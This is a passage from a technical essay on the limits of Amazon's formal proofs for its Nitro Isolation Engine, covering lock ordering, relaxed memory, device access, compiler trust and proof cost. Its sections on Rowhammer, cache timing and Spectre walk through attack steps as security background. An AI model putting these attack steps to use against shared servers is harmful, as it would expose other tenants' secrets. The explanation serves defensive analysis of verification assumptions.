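Mulligan does not say whether "correctness" includes a guarantee that every waiting core eventually gets the lock. The omission matters because Amazon also claims that the engine's functions terminate. Suppose core 1 holds lock X and waits for lock Y, while core 2 holds Y and waits for X. Both cores wait forever, even though both locks work correctly. Programmers usually prevent this by having all code acquire locks in the same fixed order, which is a property of the code that uses the locks, not of the locks themselves.

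### Joining the lock proofs to the main proof

The obvious way to connect the two bodies of work is for the Iris or Verus proof to establish the lock's contract and for the Isabelle proof to use it. Amazon has not described this connection in its articles or conference abstracts, and Amazon Science leaves the explanation of how it reasons about concurrent code to future posts. Amazon also has not announced a machine-checked theorem that spans the tools, so the connection is probably not proved.

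The join also needs an argument that correct locks make whole hypercalls atomic. The standard argument applies to a call that acquires all its locks before it releases any of them. While core 1 holds the locks, no other core can touch the data it is using, so the result is the same as if core 1's steps had run without interruption. Applying this to every call shows that any interleaving of steps is equivalent to a sequence of complete calls, as the high-level specification requires.

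A call that breaks the pattern can go wrong even if it always holds a lock when it accesses shared data. It might acquire the lock, check that frame 900 is free, release the lock, and then acquire it again to record the new owner. Another core can claim the frame in between. The lock's contract would expose this mistake, because the second acquisition does not guarantee that frame 900 is still free.

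*Specifying and Verifying the NOVA Microhypervisor in Concurrent Separation Logic* (2026) describes a different approach, in which BlueRock Security is verifying NOVA, a small C++ hypervisor, with a concurrent separation logic built on Iris. The same logic can cover NOVA's locks and hypercalls, so one proof kernel can check how they fit together. The developers consider this a significant advance over hypervisor projects that are "limited to single-threaded verification or are highly non-modular". Their verification is still in progress, while Amazon's engine is already in service.

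### Writes that become visible out of order

A correct locking algorithm can still fail on a real processor, because one core's writes may reach another core in a different order. Suppose `data` and `flag` both start at 0, and two cores run this code:

| Core 1 | Core 2 |
|---|---|
| `data = 42` | `x = flag` |
| `flag = 1` | `y = data` |

If memory handled one instruction at a time and each core's instructions stayed in order, the four instructions could run in six different orders. Core 2 would end up with (x, y) equal to (0, 0), (0, 42) or (1, 42). It could never get (1, 0), because core 1 writes 42 before it sets the flag. This memory model is called sequential consistency.

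An Arm processor does allow core 2 to read 1 for the flag and 0 for `data`. The new flag may become visible to core 2 before the new data does, or core 2 may read `data` before it reads the flag. Designers permit such reordering, known as relaxed memory, because it makes processors faster.

In a ticket lock, `serving` corresponds to `flag` and the ownership record to `data`. Core 1 records guest A as the owner of frame 900 and then adds 1 to `serving`. If core 2 sees the new value of `serving` before the new ownership record, it acquires the lock, reads the old record and gives frame 900 to guest B. The two guests then share a frame, even though the lock admitted only one core at a time.

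Arm provides special instructions to prevent this. A store-release makes a core's earlier reads and writes take effect before the store does, and a load-acquire stops later reads and writes from moving ahead of the load. A lock that uses them correctly is safe, but if a proof assumes sequential consistency, it could be completed even for a lock that omits them. Iris can support proofs with or without that assumption, depending on the memory model its users build into it. Amazon has not specified in its announcements which model its lock proofs use.

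Stage-two tables add another complication, because cores keep recent translations in a small cache of their own. When the engine takes frame 812 back from guest A, a core may still remember that guest A's page 7 leads there. The engine therefore has to follow a strict order:

1. Clear the entry in guest A's table.
2. Wait until every core's memory management unit can see the change.
3. Order all cores to discard the old translation.
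4. Wait until they have finished.
5. Scrub frame 812 and release it for reuse.

If the engine skipped step 4, guest A could read whatever guest B later put in the frame, even though every table was correct.

The Columbia group that built SeKVM dealt with relaxed memory in a separate proof. The first proof, which Columbia Engineering dates to May 2021, used a sequentially consistent model. Later that year, the group proved that if system software meets six conditions, proofs about it under sequential consistency also hold on the group's model of relaxed Arm hardware. The group then showed that SeKVM's core meets the conditions, so it did not have to redo the security proof.

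The conditions require, among other things, that locks use the right ordering instructions and that old translations be discarded in the right order. They also require that, when a shared table changes, the memory management unit find the old translation, the new one, or none, whatever order the writes become visible in. For example, suppose guest A's page 8 needs a new lower-level table. If that table starts out empty, the unit may read the link to it before the entry for frame 900 is visible, but guest A then gets a fault and no data. The faulty function from the background section would fail this condition because it briefly writes the wrong frame number.

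Amazon could use the same method and keep its Isabelle proofs about simpler memory if somebody proved that the engine meets such conditions. Amazon's articles and abstracts do not mention such a proof.

### Devices that bypass the processor

Direct memory access, in which a device such as a network card reads or writes memory on its own, bypasses the processor's address translation entirely, as Linaro, an organisation that develops software for Arm systems, points out. Arm systems therefore control devices with a separate circuit, the System Memory Management Unit or SMMU, which checks and translates the addresses that devices use. Privileged software has to keep its tables correct as well. For the toy engine, the ownership rule would need a second part:

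*If a device assigned to guest g can reach frame f, then g owns f.*

Every hypercall would have to preserve both parts. When the engine takes frame 812 back from guest A, it must also remove the frame from the SMMU's tables and wait for any transfer already under way to finish. Otherwise guest A's network card could deliver a late packet into guest B's memory.

Linaro describes a further safeguard in Arm's newer architecture for confidential computing. The hardware keeps a table of the security domain each part of memory belongs to, and both the cores and the SMMU check it. This gives some protection against a mistake in the ordinary translation tables, but privileged software still has to maintain the extra table.

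Amazon's proofs leave out device management, whereas SeKVM's verified core manages the SMMU. Part of the risk lies in Amazon's own hardware because, according to the AWS security documentation, purpose-built Nitro Cards provide the server's virtualized input and output. This is safer than allowing a guest to program an arbitrary card, but customers still have to trust the cards and their firmware.

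### Boot code

The ownership proof assumed that the server started with no guests and no table entries. Boot code has to create that state. If it left even one old entry in a table, the ownership rule would be false from the start, and hypercalls that preserve the rule when it holds would not make it true.

According to AWS, the Nitro Security Chip supports a secure boot process based on a hardware root of trust, a component that the rest of the system relies on to check its firmware. Secure boot establishes that the server is starting the software Amazon approved, but the approved boot code can still contain bugs.

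Amazon has also applied formal methods to boot code. Wilson's abstract for his June talk (2026) mentions proofs of "correctness properties of early boot firmware" as earlier work that led up to the engine. The phrase doesn't specify which properties these were or whether they cover the initial state that the engine's theorems need. For instance, the firmware could set up a table incorrectly even if all its memory accesses were valid.

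### One flipped bit

Bits in memory can also change without any instruction writing to them. In 2014 researchers reported that repeatedly reading certain rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect now known as Rowhammer. The program doing the reading needs permission to access only its own rows.

Frames 812 and 813 show what a flip could do to the engine. In binary, the numbers differ only in the last digit:

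| Frame | Binary |
|---|---|
| 812, which belongs to guest A | 1100101100 |
| 813, which belongs to guest B | 1100101101 |

If the last bit of guest A's table entry flips from 0 to 1, guest A's page 7 maps to guest B's frame. No hypercall has run, so no contract has failed, but the flip breaks the model's assumption that memory keeps its contents until something writes to it.

Servers commonly use error-correcting memory, which repairs a single wrong bit in a word and usually detects two. This makes an attack much harder, although researchers have bypassed it on some older systems by flipping several bits at once. AWS servers with Graviton2 or later processors also always encrypt instance memory. If that encryption covers the engine's tables, a flipped bit would scramble a whole block when the processor decrypted it, so an attacker could no longer choose which frame a table entry led to.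 The hardware might still not detect the damage.

This kind of encryption does not replace a correct table. If all guests' memory shares a key, the hardware decrypts a frame for any guest whose table maps to it. AWS mentions separate keys per instance only for servers that use AMD's SEV-SNP technology.

### Learning a secret from a shared cache

A guest can also learn something about its neighbour without reading any of the neighbour's memory. Data that has to come from main memory takes noticeably longer to arrive than data in a processor's cache. If two guests share a cache, one of them can use these delays to find out which parts of the cache the other has used:

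1. Guest A fills part of the cache with its own data.
2. Guest B runs for a while. If it uses memory that belongs in the same part of the cache, some of guest A's data has to make room.
3. Guest A reads its data again and times each read. A slow read shows that guest B used that part of the cache.

Suppose guest B uses a secret byte as an index into a table of 256 four-byte entries. The table takes up 1,024 bytes, and a typical cache stores data in 64-byte lines, so the table fills 16 lines with 16 entries each. If guest A detects which line guest B used, it can narrow the byte from 256 possible values to 16, which reveals four of its eight bits. Repeated measurements of different lookups can reveal more.

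Timing can leak data even without a cache. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* gives the example of a program that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. A guess with a correct first letter takes slightly longer to fail. A password of eight lower-case letters has 26^8, or about 209 billion, possible values, but an attacker who can measure the delays needs at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses.

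Software can avoid such leaks by taking the same time to run whatever the secret is. AWS does this in s2n-tls, its open-source library for encrypted connections, and has proved that secrets have a negligible effect on the library's timing. That proof covers only the secrets that s2n-tls handles, but a cloud provider has to isolate guests that run any software.

Noninterference could in principle rule out timing leaks, but only if the observer's view included how long each step takes and the model contained whatever affects that time. In a model that includes only registers and memory, a fast read and a slow one are identical.

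### Spectre and Meltdown leave the theorem true

The Spectre and Meltdown attacks became public in January 2018. They combine cache timing with speculation, which is a processor's habit of running instructions before it knows whether the program needs them. Suppose privileged code contains this line:

`if i < len { y = probe[a[i] * 64] }`

The array `a` has `len` entries, and a secret byte lies in memory beyond its end. A Spectre attack could go like this:

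1. The attacker calls the code many times with a valid i, which trains the processor to expect that the condition is true.
2. The attacker then picks an i that leads to the secret byte. Let the byte be 5.
3. While the processor is still fetching `len`, it runs the rest of the line on the expectation that the condition will hold again. It reads the 5 and loads position 320 of `probe` into the cache.
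4. The comparison turns out to be false. The processor discards the results and restores its registers, but position 320 stays in the cache.
5. The attacker uses timing to find out which part of `probe` is in the cache. Since 320 is 5 × 64, the secret is 5.

Rust's automatic checks on array access don't prevent this, because they compile to the same kind of branch. A weakest-precondition proof doesn't detect it either. When the condition is false, the model skips the code in the braces, and the real processor ends up with the same values in registers and memory as the model.

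Comparing two runs makes the gap visible. Let the secret be 5 in one run and 9 in the other:

| After the call | Secret is 5 | Secret is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| The observer's registers and memory | The same in both runs | The same in both runs |
| Position of `probe` in the cache | 320 | 576 |

If the model contains only registers and memory, the two states are still indistinguishable and the step condition holds. The condition fails if the observer can also see the cache. The theorem about the smaller model therefore remains true despite the leak, but customers have less protection than they may have thought it gave them.

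Meltdown exploited processors that could use a privileged value speculatively before the permission check took effect. The forbidden read eventually failed, as an architectural model would predict, but by then it had left traces in the cache. L1 Terminal Fault, a related attack on Intel processors, is more relevant to Amazon's proofs. During speculation, an affected processor could skip the second level of address translation and read another guest's data from the innermost cache. A proof that the hypervisor had set up every table correctly would not have prevented this. The flaw did not affect Graviton, but it shows that a hardware model may be wrong about the circuit that enforces isolation.

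### Amazon's measures against side channels

Amazon relies on hardware allocation to keep guests from exploiting side channels. AWS says that on most instance types, each guest keeps its own physical cores for as long as it runs, so no other guest uses the level 1 and level 2 caches inside them. The old A1 type is an exception because its guests share the level 2 cache. On processors that run two threads on each core at once, AWS allocates both threads to the same guest. A c5.4xlarge instance, for example, has 16 virtual processors on eight cores. Graviton cores run only one thread, so each virtual processor has a core to itself.

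Burstable instances, a cheaper kind for light workloads, may take turns on the same core. AWS clears the previous guest's state from the core at each switch. It also never merges identical memory pages from different guests, which some other hypervisors do to save memory. Merging can leak data because writing to a merged page takes longer, which reveals that another guest has an identical page.

These measures address most known attacks on processors, which AWS says have relied on shared cores. But some instance sizes may still share parts of the last-level cache, a large cache that serves many cores. AWS says they do not use the same cache lines simultaneously. This channel is narrower than a shared core, but it may still be open because step 2 of the cache attack doesn't need simultaneous use. Customers can inspect the processor layout to see whether an instance size shares this cache,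 or pay for hardware that no other customer uses.

AWS also reports that the Nitro Hypervisor was immune to L1 Terminal Fault because its address space is separate from guests' memory. That description does not mention the isolation engine, which now handles operations on guests' memory.

None of these measures follows from the isolation theorem. The theorem holds however badly the unverified hypervisor schedules guests, but protection against side channels depends on scheduling. If a faulty hypervisor ran two guests alternately on one core without clearing the core's state, one guest could measure the other's cache use even if every stage-two table stayed correct. The engine could prevent this by enforcing core allocation itself, but Amazon has not listed that among the properties it has proved.

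### Proofs that include time

A group at UNSW Sydney led by Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, has worked on closing timing channels in the operating system. Its approach, which it calls time protection, divides shared hardware between partitions where possible and resets the rest whenever the processor switches partitions.

A hypervisor can divide a large cache between guests by choosing which frames each guest gets. In a simple design, a frame's number determines which part of the cache its contents use. With four parts, the remainder after dividing the frame number by 4 might determine the part. Frames 812 and 900 both have remainder 0, while frame 813 has remainder 1. If guest A gets only frames with remainder 0 and guest B only frames with remainder 1, neither can push the other's data out of the cache, but each can use only a quarter of it. Many server processors scramble the relation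 between frames and cache locations, which makes this method harder to apply.

The kernel has to reset small caches and branch predictors inside a core instead. Resetting takes longer if the previous partition has changed more data, so the delay could leak information about that partition. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next partition. The group found in experiments that some commercial processors provide no way to reset all the relevant state, so software cannot close every channel on them.

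In 2023 the group published a machine-checked proof in Isabelle/HOL that these measures prevent timing leaks in a general model of an operating system and its hardware. The proof requires only that the time an instruction takes depend on state that the operating system has either divided or reset. The exact number of cycles doesn't have to be known. This showed that such proofs are feasible, but the theorem is about the general model, not seL4's C code.

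The hardware must still satisfy that requirement, and researchers can check whether it does by analyzing a processor's register-level design, which describes how every stored bit changes in each clock cycle. A German and American group introduced one such method in 2019. A solver compares two copies of the design that differ only in a secret and searches for a case in which the secret affects what a program can observe, including its timing. The group found that small design changes could make even fairly simple processors leak secrets, without the aggressive speculation behind Spectre.

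Register-level checks use a more detailed model than an architectural specification, but they apply only to the design examined, and much of this work has used small open-source processors. They also leave out physical effects such as Rowhammer, because the design describes what each bit should do, not how a memory chip behaves under stress. Extending Amazon's theorem to timing would require a similar result for Graviton5's cores and shared caches, and a proof that the hypervisor and the engine divide or reset everything that affects timing.

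## From the verified source to the running binary

Amazon's theorems are about μRust code inside Isabelle, but a Graviton5 server runs machine instructions. Four links connect the two, and Isabelle's kernel checks none of them:

| Link | What could differ | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| μRust in Isabelle to Rust source | The meaning of a construct, or the code itself after an edit | Conformance testing and other checks on the Rust code |
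| Rust source to binary | The compiler may translate the code wrongly | Amazon assumes that the compiler is correct, and tests the result |
| Binary to signed image | The build may use a different version of the source or different settings | Amazon's release process |
| Signed image to running engine | Someone may tamper with the image, or an update may inherit bad data | Signatures and secure boot |

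### Two versions of the same code

Amazon gave μRust its Rust-like notation by extending Isabelle's parser, according to *Isabelle/HOL*. A translation then turns the notation into functions of higher-order logic.

Isabelle's kernel checks theorems about the translated function, but not the translation itself. Rust evaluates `10 - 4 - 3` as (10 − 4) − 3, which is 3. If the grammar inside Isabelle grouped the same text as 10 − (4 − 3), the result would be 9, and Isabelle would accept a valid theorem about a different program from the one the servers run. No proof can rule out all such differences, because Rust has no complete official mathematical definition to compare with μRust.

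The μRust code and the shipped Rust code could also differ. Amazon's articles and conference abstracts do not explain how the team keeps them the same. A tool might generate one from the other, or engineers might maintain two copies. With two copies, an engineer could change `<` to `<=` in the shipped file and forget to update the μRust copy. The next proof check would still succeed because it would check the old code.

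This kind of drift is a familiar problem for users of TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the steps between them. Metadata's *TLA-Verus* (2026), a blog review of a project that translates TLA+ specifications into Verus, points out that nobody has proved that the translated specifications mean the same as the originals. The project's theorems therefore depend, like Amazon's, on a translation that people have to trust.

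### Running the specification as a program

Isabelle can generate ordinary program code from definitions that a computer is able to execute. Amazon used this to test conformance, which means running a model and the real system on the same inputs and comparing the results. For the toy engine, a test could work like this:

1. The team defines map(g, p, f) in Isabelle as a function from one state to a new state and a result. Isabelle generates a program from the definition.
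2. A test generator picks a starting state in which frame 900 is free, and the request map(A, 8, 900).
3. The test puts the real engine into the matching state and sends the request to both programs.
4. Both should report success, record guest A as the owner of frame 900 and map guest A's page 8 to it. Any difference means that the model or the code is wrong.

Whether testing finds a mismatch between the code and the model depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose the code has `<=` where the model has `<`, so they disagree only when a 64-bit number equals one particular limit. A billion uniformly random tests would have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of hitting it. A generator that tries values at and next to each limit would find it almost immediately. No choice of inputs helps if the programmer and the modeller misread the processor manual in the same way, because the two programs will then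 give the same wrong answer.

Amazon has published very little about its own tests. *Isabelle/HOL* mentions them in half a sentence, and Amazon Science leaves the subject to a future post. Neither article gives the number of tests, states whether every release must pass them, or identifies which specifications the team ran and what it compared them with. Running the hypercall specification against the engine would test the link from μRust to Rust, while running the processor model against a real chip would test the hardware assumptions from the previous section. Readers can look for more on scope and assumptions in Amazon's white paper on the engine, which Wilson describes as open for public review.

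Amazon has been more open about Cedar, its language for writing access rules. Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, discusses Cedar while explaining how verification changes when the production code is in Rust and the proofs are in Lean. The Cedar team proves theorems about a Lean model, then runs the model and the Rust program on the same randomly generated rules and requests to check that their decisions match.

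Mulligan lists other checks that bypass μRust, including Kani and property-based testing, which tries a general statement on many generated inputs. *Kani* explains that the tool starts from an intermediate form produced by the Rust compiler. The tool's results therefore apply to the Rust source, not to a second copy of it. Kani checks far less than the Isabelle proofs do, but it would probably catch some mistakes that an out-of-date μRust copy would hide.

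### Checking recorded runs against a model

The test above works best when the model allows only one output for each input. Distributed systems rarely have such models, because messages can arrive in many orders. Trace validation avoids this problem by recording what the system did and checking whether the model allows it.

Antithesis, a company that tests distributed systems, used this method on two production libraries for Raft, from etcd and HashiCorp. Raft is a protocol that keeps a log identical on several servers by electing one of them as leader. Suppose three servers record this run:

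| Recorded event | What the model requires | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Server 1 starts an election for term 5 and votes for itself | Server 1 is not already the leader | Yes |
| Server 2 votes for server 1 | Server 2 has not voted for anyone else in term 5 | Yes |
| Server 1 becomes leader | Server 1 has votes from at least two of the three servers | Yes |

Without the second event, server 1 would have only one vote, and no step of the model would match the third event. An engineer would then have to find out whether the code has a bug, the model lacks some feature of the real library, or the program failed to record a vote. Recordings also leave out many variables, so the checker searches for values of the missing ones that would make the whole run possible.

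In Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026), Rohan Padhye and Hillel Wayne describe how they had an AI model, Claude Fable 5.2, derive TLA+ models from the code of Raft libraries. They reviewed the stated safety properties by hand. Then they switched repeatedly between model checking, testing and trying to prove the properties. All three methods turned up mistakes in the libraries or places where the model was incomplete, and the work ended once the proofs went through and the model allowed every test run.

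The final theorems include Election Safety (each term has at most one leader) and State-Machine Safety (no two servers apply different entries at the same position in the log). They hold only for the modeled features of the libraries' designs, with the fixes and workarounds applied. Researchers had proved the Raft protocol correct years before, but Antithesis had still found bugs in every major implementation it tested, because programmers change the protocol for speed or add features to it. The etcd project's existing TLA+ model, made for trace validation, had gone out of date.

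Proof and trace validation catch opposite errors in a model. If the model allows too much, it will pass every trace, but the safety proof will fail because the model also allows bad behaviour. Trace validation can reveal that a model allows too little, even if the proof succeeds, because a recorded run may do something the model forbids. Neither check detects behaviour that the code can produce if the model excludes it and no test has triggered it.

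More runs reduce this risk. Couvrat (2026) reports in *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production* that Datadog, a monitoring company, compares the behaviour of its live systems with TLA+ specifications and found a subtle bug that conventional testing had missed. People also have to trust the checking tools. In *Who checks the model checkers?*, Konnov (2026) reports that developers were still finding bugs in the two main TLA+ model checkers in early 2026.

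Trace validation would be a weak test of Amazon's confidentiality theorem in particular. In the earlier example, the model allows a hypercall to return 40 or 41, and a programmer implements it as `40 + secret`. Every recorded run passes, even though the code leaks the secret. To detect the leak, a tester has to run the code twice with different secrets and compare what the observer sees.

### Unsafe code, libraries and assembly

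Rust's compiler rejects most programs that could misuse memory, but programmers can mark a block of code `unsafe` to do things the compiler can't check, such as following a raw memory address. An isolation engine almost certainly needs some unsafe code, because it has to write tables at addresses the hardware requires. It also needs processor instructions for which Rust has no ordinary syntax, such as the one that makes cores discard old address translations. Amazon does not say in its articles and abstracts how much of the engine is unsafe code or assembly, or how the proofs treat it.

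A common method is to give such an operation a contract and assume that the operation satisfies it. The published library uses a related mechanism for references. AWS Labs state the rules for references as axioms of an interface, then show that two models of memory, one abstract and one byte-level, satisfy them. This shows that the axioms don't contradict each other, but not that a particular piece of assembly obeys them. Suppose the proofs assume that `discard(A, 7)` returns only when no core still holds the old translation for guest A's page 7. If the real assembly lacks the instruction that waits for the other cores, every theorem still holds in Isabelle, but guest A can read a frame that now belongs to guest B.

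The damage from a bug in an unsafe function is hard to contain. The frame rule lets a proof about one function ignore memory that the function can't touch. But a stray write from unverified code can change any memory cell, including one that a verified function relies on.

Library code adds unsafe operations that the engine's own programmers didn't write. Cook, Delmas and colleagues note in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* that the library relies heavily on unsafe code, which its developers have tested but not verified statically. Amazon and the Rust Foundation run a public campaign to verify it. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that in the first year contributors wrote 725 small verification programs for Kani by hand and more than 50 proofs in another tool, VeriFast. The library has tens of thousands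 of functions, so the campaign turned to generating the checks automatically. Privileged software that runs without an operating system beneath it can't use the whole library, but it normally still uses the core part.

### Four ways to deal with the compiler

Even a bug-free compiler can make a verified program less secure. Suppose the engine copies a guest's registers into a local variable and fills the variable with zeros before it returns. No later code reads the variable, so an optimizing compiler may delete the zeroing. The program's results are the same, but the register values stay in memory. Programmers prevent this with special writes that the compiler must keep. Compilers also have bugs, and the Rust compiler and the LLVM toolkit it relies on are far larger than the engine.

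#### Assume that the compiler is correct

The Nitro and SeKVM proofs both rest on this assumption. It requires no extra proof work and lets engineers use the fastest compiler available. The only evidence that the binary matches the verified source is testing, and the tests count only if they run on the compiled engine.

#### Use a verified compiler

CompCert is a compiler for most of the C language that Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France developed and verified in Rocq from the mid-2000s. It translates a program through a series of intermediate languages, each a little closer to machine code. For each step, the team proved that the new program does only what the old one allowed, and these proofs combine into one theorem:

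*If the source program has no undefined behaviour and CompCert compiles it successfully, then every observable behaviour of the output is one that the source allows.*

Undefined behaviour covers errors such as reading past the end of an array, so somebody has to prove separately that the program has none. Observable behaviour means input, output and whether the program finishes. It does not include timing or data left in memory, so the compiler could delete the zeroing in the example above and still satisfy the theorem.

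For some compilation steps, the team avoided a lot of proof by verifying a checker for the output instead of the code that produces it. For example, a complicated, unverified search proposes a register for each variable, and a small verified checker tests the proposal. If two variables that the compiled program needs at the same time share a register, the checker rejects the proposal and compilation stops.

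CompCert compiles C, not Rust, and no verified Rust compiler seems to be ready for production. Amazon would have to give up Rust's checks and many of LLVM's optimizations to use CompCert.

#### Prove each binary equivalent to its source

In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein extended seL4's proof from C code to the binary without verifying a compiler. They used unmodified GCC, a standard C compiler, and checked its output:

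1. Isabelle converts each C function, as the existing proofs define it, into a graph of simple operations.
2. A second proof assistant, HOL4, converts the machine code into a similar graph, using a detailed model of Arm instructions.
3. Automatic solvers look for an input on which the two graphs behave differently. If they prove that none exists, the function passes.

To compute x + (y − x) / 2 in the midpoint function, a compiler might subtract x from y, shift the result right by one bit and add x. The solver has to prove that, for every possible value, shifting right by one bit gives the same result as halving and rounding down. Loops need more work because the compiler may have rearranged them. The tool looks for corresponding points in the source and compiled loops and proves by induction that the loops' states match whenever they reach those points.

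The method handled every function covered by the earlier C proof at GCC's first optimization level, and most of them at the second. It left out the assembly routines, as the C proof had. The seL4 project has applied it first to 32-bit Arm and later to 64-bit RISC-V, but apparently not to 64-bit Arm, which Graviton5 uses. A new binary needs a new check, even if only the compiler's settings have changed.

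This approach also removes the need to trust the team's mathematical account of C, which is now only an intermediate step between the specification and the machine code. If that account misdescribed C, either the proof about the binary would fail or the error would not affect the binary's behaviour. For Amazon, the same kind of proof would remove the need to trust both the compiler and μRust's account of Rust.

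#### Prove the machine code directly

Amazon already does this for cryptography. AWS's *Formally verified AES-XTS* describes an encryption routine that engineers wrote in 64-bit Arm assembly and verified in HOL Light, another proof assistant. Because no compiler is involved, nothing between the proof and the instructions has to be trusted. But the proof has to cover individual instructions and registers, and this routine needed the largest proof so far in Amazon's library of verified cryptographic arithmetic.

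*IsaBIL* (Griffin, Dongol and Raad, 2025) presents a framework in Isabelle/HOL for proofs about binaries, including ones compiled from Rust rather than written in assembly. It uses an existing analysis tool to translate the instructions into a simpler language, so that translation must also be trusted. AI systems also wrote proofs about compiled programs in 2026, but the two efforts that Antithesis mentions cover only single-threaded code, and Amazon's engine runs on many cores at once.

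All four approaches depend on the specification and the physical hardware. Beyond these, their trusted bases differ:

| Approach | What else must be right |
|---|---|
| Assume the compiler | The mathematical account of the source language, the entire compiler, the assembler and the linker |
| Verified compiler | The definitions of C and of the target's assembly language, the unverified first and last stages of compilation, Rocq, and the tools that turn the verified compiler into a runnable program |
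| Proof for each binary | The processor model, two proof assistants, the automatic solvers and the software that combines their results |
| Proof of machine code | The processor model and one proof assistant's kernel |

The third approach seems the best fit for Amazon because engineers could keep Rust and their usual compiler. But comparing functions one at a time would not be enough to verify concurrent code such as the locks, because compilers and Arm processors may both reorder memory accesses.

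### From the binary to a server

Even a verified binary protects customers only if their servers run it. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes how Amazon loads its hypervisor. The Nitro Controller, a separate computer on a card inside the server, keeps a cryptographically signed copy of the hypervisor on an encrypted drive. When the Controller starts, it measures its own firmware step by step. If something has changed, the Controller does not get the keys to decrypt the rest, and Amazon takes the server out of service. Otherwise, the Controller checks the main board's firmware, lets the main processors start and gives them the hypervisor on a read-only drive.

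AWS separately claims that its servers can run only tested and signed software, and that no employee can put code on them directly. The security firm NCC Group reviewed these claims in 2023, before the engine existed. AWS's description of the loading process doesn't mention the engine, though AWS presumably applies the same controls to it.

A signature shows that Amazon approved a particular sequence of bytes, but not that those bytes were built from the verified source code. An outsider could check that by building the engine from that source and comparing the result with the signed image, if the build always produces identical bytes. Saidi's plan to open the source and proofs to third parties would allow this comparison if Amazon also gave them the image and the build instructions. The articles do not mention either.

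Live updates complicate the induction behind the isolation theorem. Amazon can replace the running hypervisor while guests keep working. If it updates the engine this way, the new version starts with guests in place and with tables that the old version wrote. The toy engine's proof began from an empty server, so it would also have to show that whatever the old version leaves behind satisfies the new version's ownership rule. Otherwise, the effects of a bug in an unverified part of the old version could survive the update.

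### Fetzer's objection

Every link so far ends in an assumption about something physical. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that this is unavoidable:

1. A proof derives conclusions about abstract objects from axioms, and a program can be such an object.
2. Users want to know how a physical machine will behave when it runs the program.
3. That behaviour has physical causes, and people can learn about those only by observation, which never gives certainty.
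4. A proof therefore cannot guarantee what a running program will do.

Arithmetic has the same limit when applied to physical things. A litre of water mixed with a litre of alcohol makes slightly less than two litres, even though one plus one is two. Fetzer accepted that a proof can show what follows *if* a machine behaves as described, but he called a completely reliable guarantee of performance through verification "not even a theoretical possibility".

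Ten computer scientists replied in an angry 1989 letter that nobody in the field made the claim Fetzer had attacked. Researchers did generally know that their proofs were about models, but companies still make claims that need Fetzer's correction. Saidi tells customers that isolation is "mathematically assured across all possible scenarios", although the same article explains that the proofs concern a formal model and depend on the compiler and the hardware.

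Others replied that the argument applies to all of applied mathematics. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also reasons about an idealized bridge, and the calculation is still useful. This seems right, and it applies to testing as well. A test runs on the physical machine, but predicting the next run from the last one also requires an assumption about the machine.

In 1989 William Bevier, Warren Hunt, J Moore and William Young, working in Texas, described a compiler, an assembler and a processor's logic design that they had verified as a single stack. They had also verified a small operating-system kernel, but on a different machine model, so it was not part of that stack. Their work shows that proofs can extend down as far as a description of the circuit, but a faulty chip can differ from that description.

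Fetzer was right that a theorem about a server can only be conditional. It can show that guests stay isolated if the listed assumptions are true of the machine. Proofs can still reduce the risk by replacing some of those assumptions. If each of four assumptions has at most a 1 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 4 percent, even if the failures are related. Replacing one assumption with a proof, as the seL4 team did for the compiler, lowers that limit to about 3 percent. This arithmetic covers only the listed assumptions, and before 2018 hardly any list included speculative execution.

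## What the proofs cost and what they return

The work behind the seL4 kernel proof is better documented than the work behind any other large software proof. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) reports that the original verification took about 20 person-years over four years and produced more than 200,000 lines of Isabelle proof. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C at the time.

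In the original 2009 paper, the team attributed about nine person-years of that work to language frameworks, proof tools, automation and libraries that later projects could reuse, and about eleven to proofs about seL4 itself. Designing and programming the kernel took only about 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues estimated the overall cost at about five times that of good ordinary engineering for embedded systems, but below that of full high-assurance certification.

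By 2017 the proofs had grown to more than 600,000 lines, while the kernel had only reached about 10,000 lines of C. The team had added proofs of confidentiality and integrity, and it kept extending the proofs to new features and processors.

SeKVM took much less work than seL4. Li and colleagues report about one person-year for splitting KVM and two for the Rocq proofs about its 3,800-line core. That core is less than half the size of seL4, and the team did not have to design a new kernel.

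Amazon has disclosed much less about the Nitro Isolation Engine. Its articles and conference abstracts give the total length of the models and proofs, 330,000 lines, but not the size of the engine's code or team, or how many years the work took. The 2026 conference abstract by Becker, Chong and colleagues lists eleven authors, but that is weak evidence of how many people worked on the proofs or for how long. At seL4's original rate of 10,000 lines per person-year, the work would have taken 33 person-years, but Amazon's team used different automation, so there is no good reason to expect the same rate.

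Proof is also only part of the work of building a verified system. Amazon spent four years on a verified replacement for the engine that decides whether to authorize requests to its cloud. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* reports that specification, proofs and implementation took one third of the effort, compilation another third, and testing and validation the rest.

### Why lines of proof are a poor measure

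VeriSMo is a useful contrast to seL4. It is a small security module for virtual machines on AMD processors, which Zhou, Anjali and colleagues (2024) wrote in Rust and verified with Verus. Adding up the published counts for its parts, including some library code, gives these ratios:

| System | Lines of code | Lines of specification and proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 8,700 | 200,000 | 23 |
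| seL4, 2017 | about 10,000 | 600,000 | 60 |
| VeriSMo, 2024 | 8,800 | 19,900 | 2.3 |

Most of the 26-fold difference between seL4 and VeriSMo comes from the tools, because Verus leaves to its solver many steps that an Isabelle proof script spells out. The difference does not mean that seL4 is 26 times better assured. The line count also does not measure the extra trust that the solver requires.

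The count can also fall without any loss of assurance. In *Automation for Proof Engineering*, Matichuk (2018) wrote new automatic tactics for seL4 and used them to shrink several existing proofs drastically without changing the theorems. Duplication, on the other hand, makes proofs longer. In *Challenges and Experiences in Managing Large-Scale Proofs*, Bourke, Daum and colleagues report that engineers on two large Isabelle projects sometimes proved the same fact twice because they could not find the earlier version among thousands.

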